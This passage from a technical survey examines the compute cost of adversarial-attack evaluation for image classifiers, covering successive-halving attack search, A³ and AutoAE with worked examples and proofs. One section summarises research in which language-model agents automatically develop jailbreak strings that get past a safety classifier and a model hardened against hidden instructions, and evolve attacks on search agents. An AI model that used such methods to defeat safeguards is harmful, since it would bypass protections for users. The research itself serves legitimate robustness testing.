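This way of dropping weak candidates early is called successive halving. A hundred examples are enough to identify a useless attack but not to tell two good ones apart, because the measured success rate can easily be off by five percentage points. The search uses larger samples only for the remaining candidates.

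Each candidate also has a time limit of 0.5 to 3 seconds per point, depending on model size. If a candidate runs over the limit, the tool stops it and gives it the worst possible score.

#### Where the 4/3 comes from

Yao and colleagues claim that the search takes at most 4/3 of the time that the attack itself may use. Write *T* for the time limit, *n* for the 100 starting points, *k* for the 64 candidates, *m* for the three attacks in the sequence and *N* for the 10,000 test points. The opening round takes at most *nkT* = 6,400*T*. The next round has a quarter of the candidates and twice the points, so it takes at most half as long, and the time halves again in every later round. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, choosing one attack takes at most 2*nkT*. Running the finished sequence on every test point may take up to *mNT*, so

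$$\frac{\text{search time}}{\text{allowed run time}} \le \frac{2\,m\,n\,k\,T}{m\,N\,T} = \frac{2nk}{N} = \frac{12{,}800}{10{,}000} = 1.28$$

Yao and colleagues round this up to 4/3, but with 64 candidates the halving stops after three rounds, so the worst case is 1.12. Neither figure includes the time spent choosing the altered model, which was a small part of the total.

The ratio depends on the size of the test set but not on the length of the sequence or the time limit. On 1,000 test points instead of 10,000, the same search could take up to 12.8 times as long as the allowed run, because the search time doesn't depend on how many points the evaluator then attacks.

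The bound also compares the search time with the attack's time limit, and most of the attacks the search found ran much faster than their limit. Across the 24 models, under the standard settings, the searches took 192 GPU hours in total and running the attacks they found took 65. AutoAttack took 109 GPU hours on the same models. For every model, searching for an attack and running it took longer in total than running AutoAttack.

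#### What the extra time bought

Yao and colleagues report that their attacks produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of the 24 models, and results of similar strength on the other 14, typically in half the run time. These are some of their results, with times in minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU:

| Defense | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, found attacks | AutoAttack time | Found attacks' time | Search time |
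|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.78% | 44.69% | 25 | 20 | 88 |
| Most robust leaderboard model | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 226 | 761 |
| Input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | 19 | 17 | 99 |
| Adversarial training with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 462 | 900 |
| Detector that rejects suspect inputs | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
| Same detector, sequence of eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |
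| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 100 | 179 |
| Same defense, limit of 30 seconds | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |

On ordinary adversarially trained models, the search finds almost nothing that AutoAttack misses, and its only benefit is speed. On the most robust model, the found attacks save 592 minutes per run, so two runs are enough to recover the 761 minutes spent searching. On the smaller model in the top row, they save 5 minutes per run, and recovering the search time takes 18 runs.

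On these models, much of the search was also redundant. When no candidate broke any of the sampled points, the tool used the loss as a tie-breaker, which is how weak attacks such as the single gradient step ended up second or third in some sequences. The first attack had already broken nearly all the points that the full sequence would break, yet the tool spent up to two thirds of its search time choosing the other two.

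The gains were much larger on defenses that do something other than train the model harder, and the two largest gains took more than the standard budget. The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes gradients unreliable. With a one-second limit per point, the search lowered accuracy by 1.35 points, not enough to count among the ten successes. With a 30-second limit, it selected NES, which estimates gradients from score queries and lowered accuracy by 47 points. NES makes 8,000 to 320,000 queries per point at the settings the search allowed. Searching for the attack and running it took about 64 GPU hours in total, compared with 2.6 for AutoAttack.

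A time limit keeps a search practical by excluding slow attacks, but some defenses can be broken only by a slow attack. The evaluator can't tell from the search results when this has happened, because 63.56% looks like confirmation of AutoAttack's 64.91%. Yao and colleagues list as a limitation of the tool that its search doesn't account for an attack's run time, so adding slow attacks can make the search impractical.

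Shortening the search itself did much less harm. Using 50 starting points instead of 100 halved the search time and raised average accuracy on eight models from 9.96% to 10.12%. AutoAttack left average accuracy at 12.87% on the same models, so the shorter search kept about 95% of the improvement over AutoAttack.

### Building every attack instead of searching

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues tested every combination of a fixed set of parts instead of searching. They broke eight known attacks into four loss functions, four optimizers, three distances and three saliency maps (rules for deciding which pixels matter most). Two further features, random starts and a method for keeping pixel values valid, can each be on or off. That gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new.

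Each attack ran for 1,000 steps in ten trials. Across all the attacks, this comes to 5.76 million gradient steps per input for each model. Most attacks had converged within 100 steps. The results show how much a search could gain at best and whether that amount depends on how the evaluator counts cost, though no evaluator would test a defense this way.

To count compute, Sheatsley and colleagues add time to the size of the change:

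$$B = \lVert\text{change}\rVert_p + \theta \times T$$

*T* is the time the attack needs, and θ is the weight given to time. The usual comparison sets θ = 0. At θ = 2, the attacker cares twice as much about time as about the size of the change. For each value of *B*, they then record the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks reached. They call this curve the Pareto Ensemble Attack, and they rank real attacks by the area between each attack's curve and this one.

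The Pareto Ensemble Attack is an upper bound on how well any of the 576 attacks can do, though a stronger attack outside the set could beat it. Nobody can run it with only the compute reported for it, because it picks the best attack at each compute level after all 576 have finished, and the reported figure leaves out the compute used to run the others.

No single attack matched the bound everywhere. The effect of counting time on the ranking depended on the distance. For MNIST models under ℓ∞, the attacks that did best at θ = 0 also did best at θ = 2. Under ℓ2 the ranking changed gradually as θ grew, and under ℓ0, which counts how many pixels change, giving time any weight produced a very different ranking. One reason is that some attacks need a gradient for every class score instead of one for the loss, so each step takes more compute as the number of classes grows.

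The rankings also depended on the model. Under ℓ2 with time ignored, the ten best attacks on an ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. The CIFAR-10 rankings didn't carry over to any of the other six datasets. Mao and colleagues' chain did carry over from CIFAR-10 to MNIST and ImageNet, but only between adversarially trained image models. It is therefore reasonable to reuse the results of one search to test more models of the same kind, but risky to rely on them for a new kind of defense.

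### What language-model agents spend

Since 2025, researchers have also used language-model agents, which can write and run code, to search for attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the paper and code for each of 75 image defenses and asked for working adversarial examples. The best agent on the 51 research defenses broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of the 24 defenses written as teaching exercises, but only 13% of the research ones. Setting up the test also took work. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, the team could get the code from only 46 to run, and most of the rest still did not run after a few hours of manual effort.

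*Claudini* (2026) reports much better results on a different kind of target. Its agents attacked language models. An attack here is a short string of text that an algorithm adjusts until the model gives the output the attacker wants. Starting from 33 published methods, the agents wrote algorithms to find these strings, ran them, looked at the results and tried again.

*Claudini* allowed less computation for a whole search than for a single attack in the final test. In one setting, the target was an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Each of the 100 experiments in a search could use 10¹⁵ floating-point operations, for a total of 10¹⁷, excluding the computation for the agent itself. A single attack in the final test could use 3 × 10¹⁷. Two separate searches found attacks that succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 held-out harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published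 method.

The agents also needed far fewer trials than a conventional search. *Claudini* compares them with Optuna, a standard tool for tuning settings, which ran 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. The agent beat the best of those 2,500 trials with its sixth experiment, and by its 82nd its loss was ten times lower. The resulting algorithm, which the agent had developed on other, smaller models, then succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist hidden instructions. The best Optuna-tuned method succeeded 82% of the time.

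Some of this efficiency comes from earlier research. When the agent started with only one published method and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library.

Searching for attacks on agents can also take a lot of compute. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) describes attacks that evolve over three rounds against search agents, which are language models that look things up online. Fifteen runs, covering five target models and three datasets, took 345 hours, 296,861 API calls and about 1.48 billion tokens. That averages 23 hours and nearly 100 million tokens per run, including auditing how the targets reasoned. Each new target model needs its own runs.

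## 2022: deciding which test points to keep attacking

An attack found by search still runs on every surviving image, and most of those images never break. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Ye Liu and colleagues try to save passes by choosing which survivors to keep attacking. They use a single gradient attack, PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss (which they call the margin loss), and restart it many times. Before each restart, they pick starting points to suit the model and drop the images that look hardest to break. Both this method and Yao and colleagues' unrelated search tool are abbreviated A³.

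An early version won a contest that limited attacks to an average of fewer than 100 backward and 200 forward passes per image. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 1,600 teams took part. Liu's team came first, with attacks that made the defended models misclassify 51.104% of the images, compared with 50.887% for the sixth team.

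### Starting points that suit the model

Restarts help only if the runs end up in different places. A random point within the radius changes the pixels but may hardly change the model's output scores. Output-diversified initialization (ODI), which Tashiro, Song and Ermon introduced in 2020, changes the scores directly. For each image it draws a random direction *w*, with one number between −1 and 1 for every class. It then takes a few gradient steps that push the scores *f(x)* in that direction:

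$$v = \frac{\nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x) \rVert}, \qquad x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\big)$$

These steps tend to raise the truck score if the number for "truck" is positive and lower it if the number is negative. The ordinary attack then starts from the resulting image.

Liu and colleagues tested whether some starting directions work better than others. They ran ODI on 11 defended models with 50 restarts per image, each with seven initialization steps and 30 attack steps. For every successful attack, they recorded the weights that the starting direction gave to the true class and to the wrong class the model chose. If the direction made no difference, both weights would average about zero.

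On most models, the average was negative for the true class and positive for the wrong one, so an attack was more likely to succeed if it began by lowering the right score and raising a wrong one. On others, including the Feature Scatter and Interpolation defenses, both averages were positive. The usual pattern was reversed on the Regularization defense, where successful attacks tended to begin by making the model more confident in the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that gradient masking causes these odd cases. The accuracy figures support this explanation, since the Regularization model had 52.77% accuracy under PGD and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

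Adaptive Direction Initialization (ADI) exploits the bias. The first restart uses random directions, as ODI does. ADI then collects the set *W* of directions that led to a success, adds them up and keeps only the sign for each class *c*:

$$\kappa_c = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{w \in W} w^{c}\Big)$$

Later restarts draw new directions that lean the same way. Write *y* for the true class and *j* for one other class that ADI picks at random:

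$$w^{y} \sim \begin{cases} U(-0.5,\ 0.1) & \text{if } \kappa_y < 0 \\ U(-0.1,\ 0.5) & \text{if } \kappa_y > 0 \end{cases} \qquad\quad w^{j} = 0.8\,\kappa_j$$

*U* means a uniform random draw, so the true class gets the favored sign five times out of six. The other classes, eight of the ten on CIFAR-10, get random numbers between −1 and 1, which keeps the starting points varied. Learning the bias takes no extra passes, because the first restart would run anyway.

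The formula for κ is ambiguous, but the method presumably sorts classes by their role for each image (the true class, the most likely wrong class and so on), since the statistics are sorted that way. Taken literally, the formula mixes images whose true class is "cat" with images that the attack pushed towards "cat", and the two tendencies would partly cancel.

To check that the bias matters, Liu and colleagues also ran ADI with the directions reversed. Each version had 150 steps per image. These are the robust accuracies for four of the 11 defenses they tested:

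| Defense | Reversed | Random (ODI) | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 60.00% | 59.91% | 59.73% |
| Pre-training | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

ADI gave the lowest accuracy on all 11 defenses. On seven ordinary ones, it lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points more than random directions did, and even the reversed directions did less than 0.4 points worse than random ones. The starting direction mattered more on the other four, where gradients are least reliable and ADI's advantage over random directions was 0.39 to 2.51 points.

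Methods of this kind need several restarts to be effective. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds variety within a single run by moving farther between steps, so that it approaches more of the wrong classes. The attack beat Auto-PGD on more than 90% of 30 defended models.

### Abandoning the survivors that look hardest

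The team that finished third in the contest estimated that about half of the images break easily, 40% almost never break, and the remaining 10% break only after many steps. Suppose an evaluator can run an average of 100 steps per image and the easy half breaks within five steps. Dividing the rest equally gives each unbroken image 195 steps. If the evaluator could recognize after five steps which images almost never break and stop attacking them, each image in the last 10% would get 955 steps.

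Liu and colleagues use the margin loss to guess which images an attack won't break. The loss is negative while the model still classifies an image correctly and reaches zero when the attack succeeds. To test the guess on five defended models, they attacked every image with ODI for 2,000 steps. They labeled images "easy" if the attack succeeded and "hard" if it failed, then attacked again and tracked how the easy images ranked by loss. After 100 steps, an easy image might rank only in the top 60%, but with more steps it rose to the top 5% or even the top 0.1%.

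Some of that rise is automatic, because an image that is about to break has a loss near zero and so ranks near the top. An evaluator who wants to save compute needs the early ranking, which is less accurate. Also, "hard" means only that 2,000 steps of one kind of attack failed.

Since the ranking improves with time, the rule abandons few images at first. At restart *r*, counting from zero, it sorts the images by loss, drops a share ς from the bottom and attacks the rest for *N* steps:

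$$\varsigma_r = \varphi + r\,\iota, \qquad N_r = \gamma + r\,\nu$$

Liu and colleagues set φ to 0 and ι to 0.1. After the share reaches 90%, it rises to 93.5% and then 97%. The first restart has γ = 25 steps, and each later restart adds ν = 5 until the count reaches 50. Every restart also has seven initialization steps.

Here are five restarts with these values on 1,000 test points, of which the model classifies 900 correctly. The survivor counts are made up.

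| Restart | Survivors | Share dropped | Points attacked | Steps per point | Total steps (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 900 | 0% | 900 | 32 | 28,800 |
| r = 1 | 550 | 10% | 495 | 37 | 18,315 |
| r = 2 | 540 | 20% | 432 | 42 | 18,144 |
| r = 3 | 530 | 30% | 371 | 47 | 17,437 |
| r = 4 | 525 | 40% | 315 | 52 | 16,380 |

The five restarts take at most 99,076 steps. Attacking every survivor each time would take 124,040, so the rule saves a fifth. The saving grows in later restarts, and over the twelve needed to reach 97%, a survivor gets 254 steps on average instead of 609. The number ranges from 32 for an image that always ranks last to the full 609 for one that always ranks first. AutoAttack gives every survivor 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 score queries.

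The paper doesn't specify whether the share applies to the survivors, as in the table, or to all test points. Its pass counts fit the first reading better. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Liu and colleagues tested, applying the share to the survivors gives about 170 backward passes per test point, while applying it to all test points gives about 105. They measured 220, so the code probably runs for longer than the description implies.

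### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Liu and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models, using the same settings throughout. A³ gave lower robust accuracy on all 47, by an average of 0.1 points, or about ten images in 10,000. Measured accuracy is an upper bound, so the lower number is the better estimate. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 results, with forward and backward passes added together:

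| Defense | PGD | AutoAttack | A³ | AutoAttack passes (millions) | A³ passes (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT (largest network) | 66.75% | 65.88% | 65.78% | 64.1 | 6.7 |
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.08% | 53.01% | 52.4 | 5.4 |
| Feature Scatter | 54.63% | 36.62% | 36.31% | 38.2 | 16.5 |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 36.45% | 36.21% | 38.5 | 16.7 |
| Regularization | 52.77% | 1.35% | 0.89% | 5.4 | 3.3 |

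The paper's main claim is that A³ needs a tenth of the iterations. That figure comes from forward passes, of which A³ used 10.4 times fewer on average. It used 5.4 times fewer backward passes, which usually take longer, so the speedup is probably between 5.4 and 10.4 times.

The count is fair to AutoAttack because it excludes the passes that AutoAttack avoids by skipping points it has already broken. On the ULAT model it comes to 5,120 forward and 1,290 backward passes per test point, within 2% of what AutoAttack's settings predict. Square Attack, a gradient-free attack that A³ omits, accounts for about 33 million of the 51 million forward passes on that model. Without it, AutoAttack would use about four times as many forward passes as A³, instead of eleven. Much of the saving therefore comes from omitting Square Attack, not from how A³ chooses test points.

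On seven defended ImageNet models, A³ used 4.5 to 5.7 times fewer forward passes than AutoAttack. Accuracy under A³ was the same as under AutoAttack for one model and at most 0.14 points lower for the other six.

An outside comparison also favors A³. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks, compared its published results with those of Auto Conjugate Gradient, the attack that Yamamura and colleagues later improved. A³ broke more images on all but one of the CIFAR-10 models that both attacks' papers had tested, and the average gap was 0.43 points.

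### When the loss is a bad guide

If the rule stops the attack on an image that more steps would have broken, the reported robust accuracy is too high. The rule never marks an image as broken without an adversarial example, so it can't make the reported accuracy too low.

On ordinary defenses, the steps saved by discarding images seem to break more images than are lost to these mistakes. Liu and colleagues added the discarding rule to four attacks that already used ADI and ran each on four defenses, with the total number of steps fixed at 500 per image. The rule lowered measured accuracy in all 16 cases, by 0.04 to 0.40 points on three ordinary defenses and by 1.17 to 1.67 points on Feature Scatter.

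Masked gradients make it harder to decide which images to keep attacking. The loss measures only one attack's progress, and an attack that follows useless gradients makes no progress even on images that other attacks break easily. On the defense with jumping outputs, for example, Square Attack broke many images that targeted Auto-PGD missed. On such a defense, A³ would rank the surviving images by the losses of failed gradient runs and abandon the lowest-ranked ones, and it has no gradient-free attack to try on them. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives Square Attack as a reason to trust AutoAttack's results. An evaluator can also split the steps among different attacks, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) does.

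The choice of loss helps a little. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the margin loss as notably resilient to gradient problems. This loss keeps gradients from rounding to zero, which stalls attacks on cross-entropy, but it can't correct gradients that point the wrong way.

The evidence for the ranking doesn't cover models with masked gradients. Liu and colleagues studied the ranking on five defenses, and PGD came within two points of AutoAttack on all of them, which suggests that the defenses' gradients were reliable. The contest doesn't provide the missing evidence either, because its organizers admitted only adversarially trained models with usable gradients and no randomness.

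A³ beat AutoAttack on the defenses that Liu and colleagues suspect of masking, but its result on one of them, Feature Scatter, is weak evidence for the rule as published. A³ made 544 backward passes per test point on that model, while the published schedule allows at most about 230 in its twelve restarts, even if no image breaks. Reaching 544 would take more than 200 further restarts at the 97% rate, so the code probably did something on this model that the paper doesn't describe.

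Other teams in the contest judged difficulty differently. The third-placed team attacked each image for five steps at twice the allowed radius and dropped the ones that survived, because an image with no adversarial example within the larger radius can't have one within the smaller. Five failed steps don't prove that there is none, though by the team's own count the test wrongly dropped only about one image in 10,000. The fifth-placed team used the loss to pick the most promising starting points, but warned that the loss only partly predicts success and does so better after more steps. The sixth-placed team gave more steps to the images that were harder to break, the opposite of what the winners did. It finished 0.217 points behind them, but every team had changed several things at once, so the scores don't show which rule is best.

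Evaluators have since applied the same premise, that long attacks on robust images find little, in cruder ways. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reports that FAB and Square Attack are much slower than Auto-PGD and rarely break images that Auto-PGD could not. It drops both when estimating how close images are to the boundary but keeps them for the final robustness test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves compute in the test itself by dropping FAB, cutting the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and using a quarter of the CIFAR test images, on the grounds that more steps on robust images don't help much. Unlike A³, it doesn't give the saved steps to more promising images. With 2,500 images, the sampling error on a robust accuracy near 60% is about one point, or ten times A³'s average gain over AutoAttack.

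Evaluators can estimate the error from abandoning survivors by running the full AutoAttack on 300 randomly chosen abandoned images. This takes at most 2.9 million passes, less than half of what A³ used on the ULAT model. If none of the 300 breaks, evaluators can be 95% confident that AutoAttack would break no more than about 1% of the abandoned images. On a model where two thirds of the test points survive, the error could still be up to about 0.7 percentage points. If several break, the loss did not reliably show which images to abandon on that model, and the other abandoned images need attacking too.

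## 2022: dividing a budget among attacks by gain per step

A³ uses a single attack and chooses which images to spend its steps on. AutoAE does the opposite. It allots every survivor the same number of steps and chooses how to divide those steps among several attacks. Shengcai Liu, Fu Peng and Ke Tang introduced it in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. (Ye Liu, whose team built A³, is a different researcher.)

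AutoAE needs a pool of existing attacks and a set of images that one defended model classifies correctly. It builds an ensemble as a list of attacks, each paired with a number of steps, such as FAB for 63 steps. The evaluator caps the total number of steps. Every attack starts from the original image, unlike in the chains that Mao and colleagues searched for.

Liu, Peng and Tang judge an ensemble *E* by two numbers. The success rate *Q(E)* is the share of the images that at least one of its attacks breaks. The expected number of steps is

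$$C(E) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(1 - Q(E_t)\big)$$

where *E* with the subscript *t* is the ensemble cut off after *t* steps. Each term is the share of images still unbroken at that moment, so the sum is the average number of steps that an image takes to break. If half the images break at step 100 and the other half at step 300, the average is 200.

### The greedy rule

AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble. In each round it considers every pair of an attack *a* and a step count *t*, and computes how much success the pair would add per step:

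$$\frac{Q(E + (a,t)) - Q(E)}{t}$$

It adds the pair with the highest value, choosing the shorter run if there is a tie. It stops when the best pair would break nothing new or push the total over the cap.

Finally, AutoAE shrinks the ensemble by keeping only the longer run when the same attack appears twice, assuming that a longer run breaks every image a shorter one does. This is not always true of Auto-PGD, which sets its step sizes according to the length of the run, so a 32-step run can break an image that a 160-step run misses. Runs that AutoAE later removes still count towards the cap while it builds the ensemble.

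The greedy rule needs the success rates of many possible ensembles, but AutoAE doesn't have to run any of them. It runs each attack once at each length, stores which images broke, and works out the success rate of any combination from those results. The code, on GitHub under the account LeegerPENG, keeps one results file for each attack and distance, and separate scripts read those files to build the ensembles.

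### A case with ten points

Suppose the model classifies ten test points correctly and the pool holds three attacks, each with a fixed number of steps. X takes 100 steps and breaks points 1 to 5. Y takes 400 steps and breaks points 1 to 4 and 6 to 8. Z takes 100 steps and breaks points 6 and 7. No attack breaks points 9 and 10. For simplicity, each attack breaks its points only on its last step. The table shows how many new points each attack would break per 100 steps.

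| Round | X | Y | Z | Greedy choice | Steps so far | Points broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.75 | 2 | X | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | Z | 200 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Y | 600 | 8 |

The greedy ensemble needs 600 steps to break eight points. X followed by Y breaks the same eight in 500 steps, because Y also breaks the two points that Z breaks. The greedy ensemble is ahead at 200 steps, with seven points broken against five, but it has still broken only seven at 500 steps.

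With a cap of 500 steps, AutoAE would stop after Z, with seven points broken and 300 steps unused, because adding Y would take the total to 600. The shrinking rule doesn't help, because it removes only repeated runs of the same attack. Liu, Peng and Tang suggest letting the algorithm delete or swap pairs so that it can continue in such cases. With a higher cap, deleting Z at the end would turn the 600-step ensemble into the 500-step one.

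Which ensemble takes fewer steps depends on how many points never break. If the evaluator skips broken points, the greedy order takes 2,700 steps (10 points × 100, then 5 × 100, then 3 × 400), and X followed by Y takes 3,000 (10 × 100, then 5 × 400). The greedy order takes fewer here because Z removes two points before the 400-step run. But every further point that never breaks adds 600 steps to the greedy order and only 500 to X followed by Y. The totals are equal at five unbreakable points out of 13 (38%), and with more than five, X followed by Y takes fewer steps. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model that AutoAE attacked, 72% of the correctly classified images survived. The greedy order is therefore good at breaking points early, but it may not take the fewest steps in a full evaluation of a strong defense.

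### Why each attack adds less than the one before

The greedy rule has a guarantee because the success rate is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding an attack never lowers the success rate. Submodular means that an attack adds no more to an ensemble than it would to any subset of that ensemble.

Both follow from looking at one image at a time. An ensemble breaks an image if any of its attacks does, so a further attack can't undo a success. That gives monotonicity. For submodularity, let *F* be an ensemble that contains all the attacks in *E* and perhaps some others. Suppose a new attack *a* breaks an image that *F* does not. Then *E* doesn't break it either, because every attack in *E* is also in *F*. So every image that *a* adds to *F* is one that it also adds to *E*. Averaging over the images gives

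$$Q(F + a) - Q(F) \;\le\; Q(E + a) - Q(E)$$

In the ten-point case, Y adds three points after X but only one after X and Z.

The proof requires each attack to give the same result regardless of which attacks ran before it. Liu, Peng and Tang therefore fixed the attacks' random seeds, and they tested only defenses without randomness. Chains of attacks don't meet this condition because an early attack makes it easier for a later one to succeed, so an attack can add more to a long chain than to a short one.

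### The two guarantees

Both guarantees come from Streeter and Golovin's *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*. They studied the general problem of dividing time among activities to finish a set of tasks, and tested their method by dividing processor time among programs from a 2007 competition for solving logic problems.

For the success rate, suppose that the greedy rule has made *m* picks, which take *T* steps in total. Let *Q\** be the highest success rate that any ensemble can reach in *T* steps. Before pick *j*, the greedy ensemble has a lower success rate, and the gap to *Q\** is Δ with the subscript *j*. Now imagine adding the whole of the best ensemble to the greedy one. The combined success rate would be at least *Q\**, so the addition would gain at least the gap, using at most *T* steps. By submodularity, the pairs in the best ensemble would gain at least that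 much in total if the evaluator added each of them separately. At least one of them must therefore gain Δ/*T* or more per step. The greedy rule picks the pair with the highest gain per step, so a pick of *t* steps closes at least a fraction *t*/*T* of the gap:

$$\Delta_{j+1} \le \Delta_j\left(1 - \frac{t_j}{T}\right)$$

The gap starts at *Q\**, and the step counts add up to *T*. The product of the *m* factors is largest when all picks have the same length, so

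$$\Delta_{m+1} \;\le\; Q^{*}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{m} \;<\; \frac{Q^{*}}{e}$$

The greedy ensemble therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%, of the best possible success rate with the same number of steps.

The guarantee for expected steps is that, with no cap on the total, the greedy ensemble takes at most four times as many steps on average to break an image as the best ensemble does. The proof compares two curves that show the share of unbroken images over time. When pick *j* begins, the greedy ensemble has a share *R* of the images left, and the pick breaks a share *s* per step. By the argument above, no ensemble can do better than *s* per step on top of what the greedy one has already broken. After *R*/(2*s*) steps, then, even the best ensemble must have at least *R*/2 of the images left. Taking these limits for all picks together gives a staircase that lies under the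 best ensemble's curve and has an area of

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_j R_j\,t_j$$

The area under the greedy curve is at most the same sum without the ¼, and the area under each curve is that ensemble's expected number of steps.

Streeter and Golovin note that guaranteeing more than 63.2%, or a factor below 4, is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it for every large problem in a reasonable time.

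### How much the guarantees are worth

For testing defenses, 63.2% is a loose guarantee. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and the best ensemble breaks 45 of them, the greedy ensemble could break as few as 29 and still meet the bound. That would leave 61% accuracy, compared with 45% for the best ensemble. The theorem rules out very poor results, but it can't explain the improvements that AutoAE reports, which are a few hundredths of a point.

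The guarantee also holds only at step counts where a greedy pick ends. Liu, Peng and Tang state it for any number of steps up to the total, which is more than their proof supports. Suppose one attack breaks 1 image in 10 steps and another breaks 50 in 1,000. The greedy rule picks the short attack first because it gains 0.1 images per step, compared with 0.05 for the long one. With a cap of 1,000 steps, the long attack no longer fits, so AutoAE stops with one broken image, whereas the long attack alone would have broken 50.

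*Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (2020) proves the 63.2% guarantee under a hard cap for a method that tries every possible pair of starting elements and spends the rest of the budget greedily after each. For AutoAE, that would mean starting from every possible pair of attack runs, which takes no further passes through the model if the results are stored.

AutoAE's problem was small enough to solve exactly. For the ℓ∞ distance, it had five attacks with eight possible lengths each. If no attack needs to appear twice, which the shrinking rule also assumes, each attack has nine options (eight lengths or none), giving 9⁵ = 59,049 possible ensembles. A computer can score all of them from the stored results in seconds and keep the best one under the cap. The greedy rule saves much computation only when the pool is much larger.

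A more basic problem with the factor of 4 is that if some images never break, the expected number of steps is infinite for every ensemble, so the bound is uninformative. For this reason, Streeter and Golovin cut off the sum that defines expected steps at a fixed time in part of their analysis, and *Scenario Submodular Cover* (2016) restates the factor of 4 for schedules that end when they have covered everything. An evaluator can also keep the sum finite by leaving out the images that no attack in the pool breaks. This doesn't change the greedy picks, since those images add nothing to any attack's gain. But the bound then covers only the steps spent on images that break, and on robust models most of the compute goes to the images that don't.

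### Building the ensembles

Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2. The pool held 11 attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, FAB, Carlini–Wagner and the multi-targeted attack, each in an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 version
- DDN, a minimum-norm attack for ℓ2 only

Each attack had one restart and eight possible lengths. These ranged from 32 to 256 steps for the two kinds of Auto-PGD, from 63 to 504 for the multi-targeted attack, FAB and DDN, and from 125 to 1,000 for Carlini–Wagner. A whole ensemble could use at most 1,000 steps.

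For each distance, the build used one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images. The models were deliberately dated, ranking 49th for ℓ∞ and 14th for ℓ2 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their lowest known robust accuracy. This tests whether ensembles built on weak models still work on stronger ones.

Filling the ℓ∞ results table requires running 40 combinations of attack and length. If each is run separately, that takes up to 11,340 steps per image, or about 57 million steps for all 5,000 images. The finished ensemble could attack nearly 90,000 images in the same number of steps. Even so, AutoAE needed only around half the GPU hours of the search by Mao and colleagues, according to Liu, Peng and Tang's measurements.

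AutoAE made seven picks for ℓ∞ and shrank them to four runs:

| Attack | Steps |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 32 |
| FAB | 63 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 160 |
| Multi-targeted | 378 |
| **Total** | **633** |

With three passes per FAB step and two per step for the other attacks, the ensemble takes about 1,330 passes for each survivor, a seventh of AutoAttack's 9,727. This assumes that the multi-targeted attack's 378 steps are the total for all target classes, which fits with Liu, Peng and Tang treating steps and gradient evaluations as the same thing. But they took that attack from the code of Mao and colleagues, whose step counts for it are per class. If the 378 steps are also per class, nine classes take 3,402 steps and the ensemble takes about 7,400 passes, three quarters of AutoAttack's total. The greedy rule would then have counted only a ninth of the attack's steps.

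The published details of the ℓ2 ensemble are inconsistent. According to the text, the ensemble shrank to three attacks, but the list has four, and DDN has 625 steps although its longest allowed run was 504.

### Results on 45 defenses

Liu, Peng and Tang ran the two ensembles unchanged on 45 leading defenses, using all 10,000 test images for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet. On 29 defenses, the measured accuracy was lower than the lowest known figure from earlier attacks. On 14 it was the same, and on two it was 0.02 and 0.03 percentage points higher.

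| Dataset and distance | Defenses | New lowest accuracy | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 15 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 4 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.18 to 1.44 |

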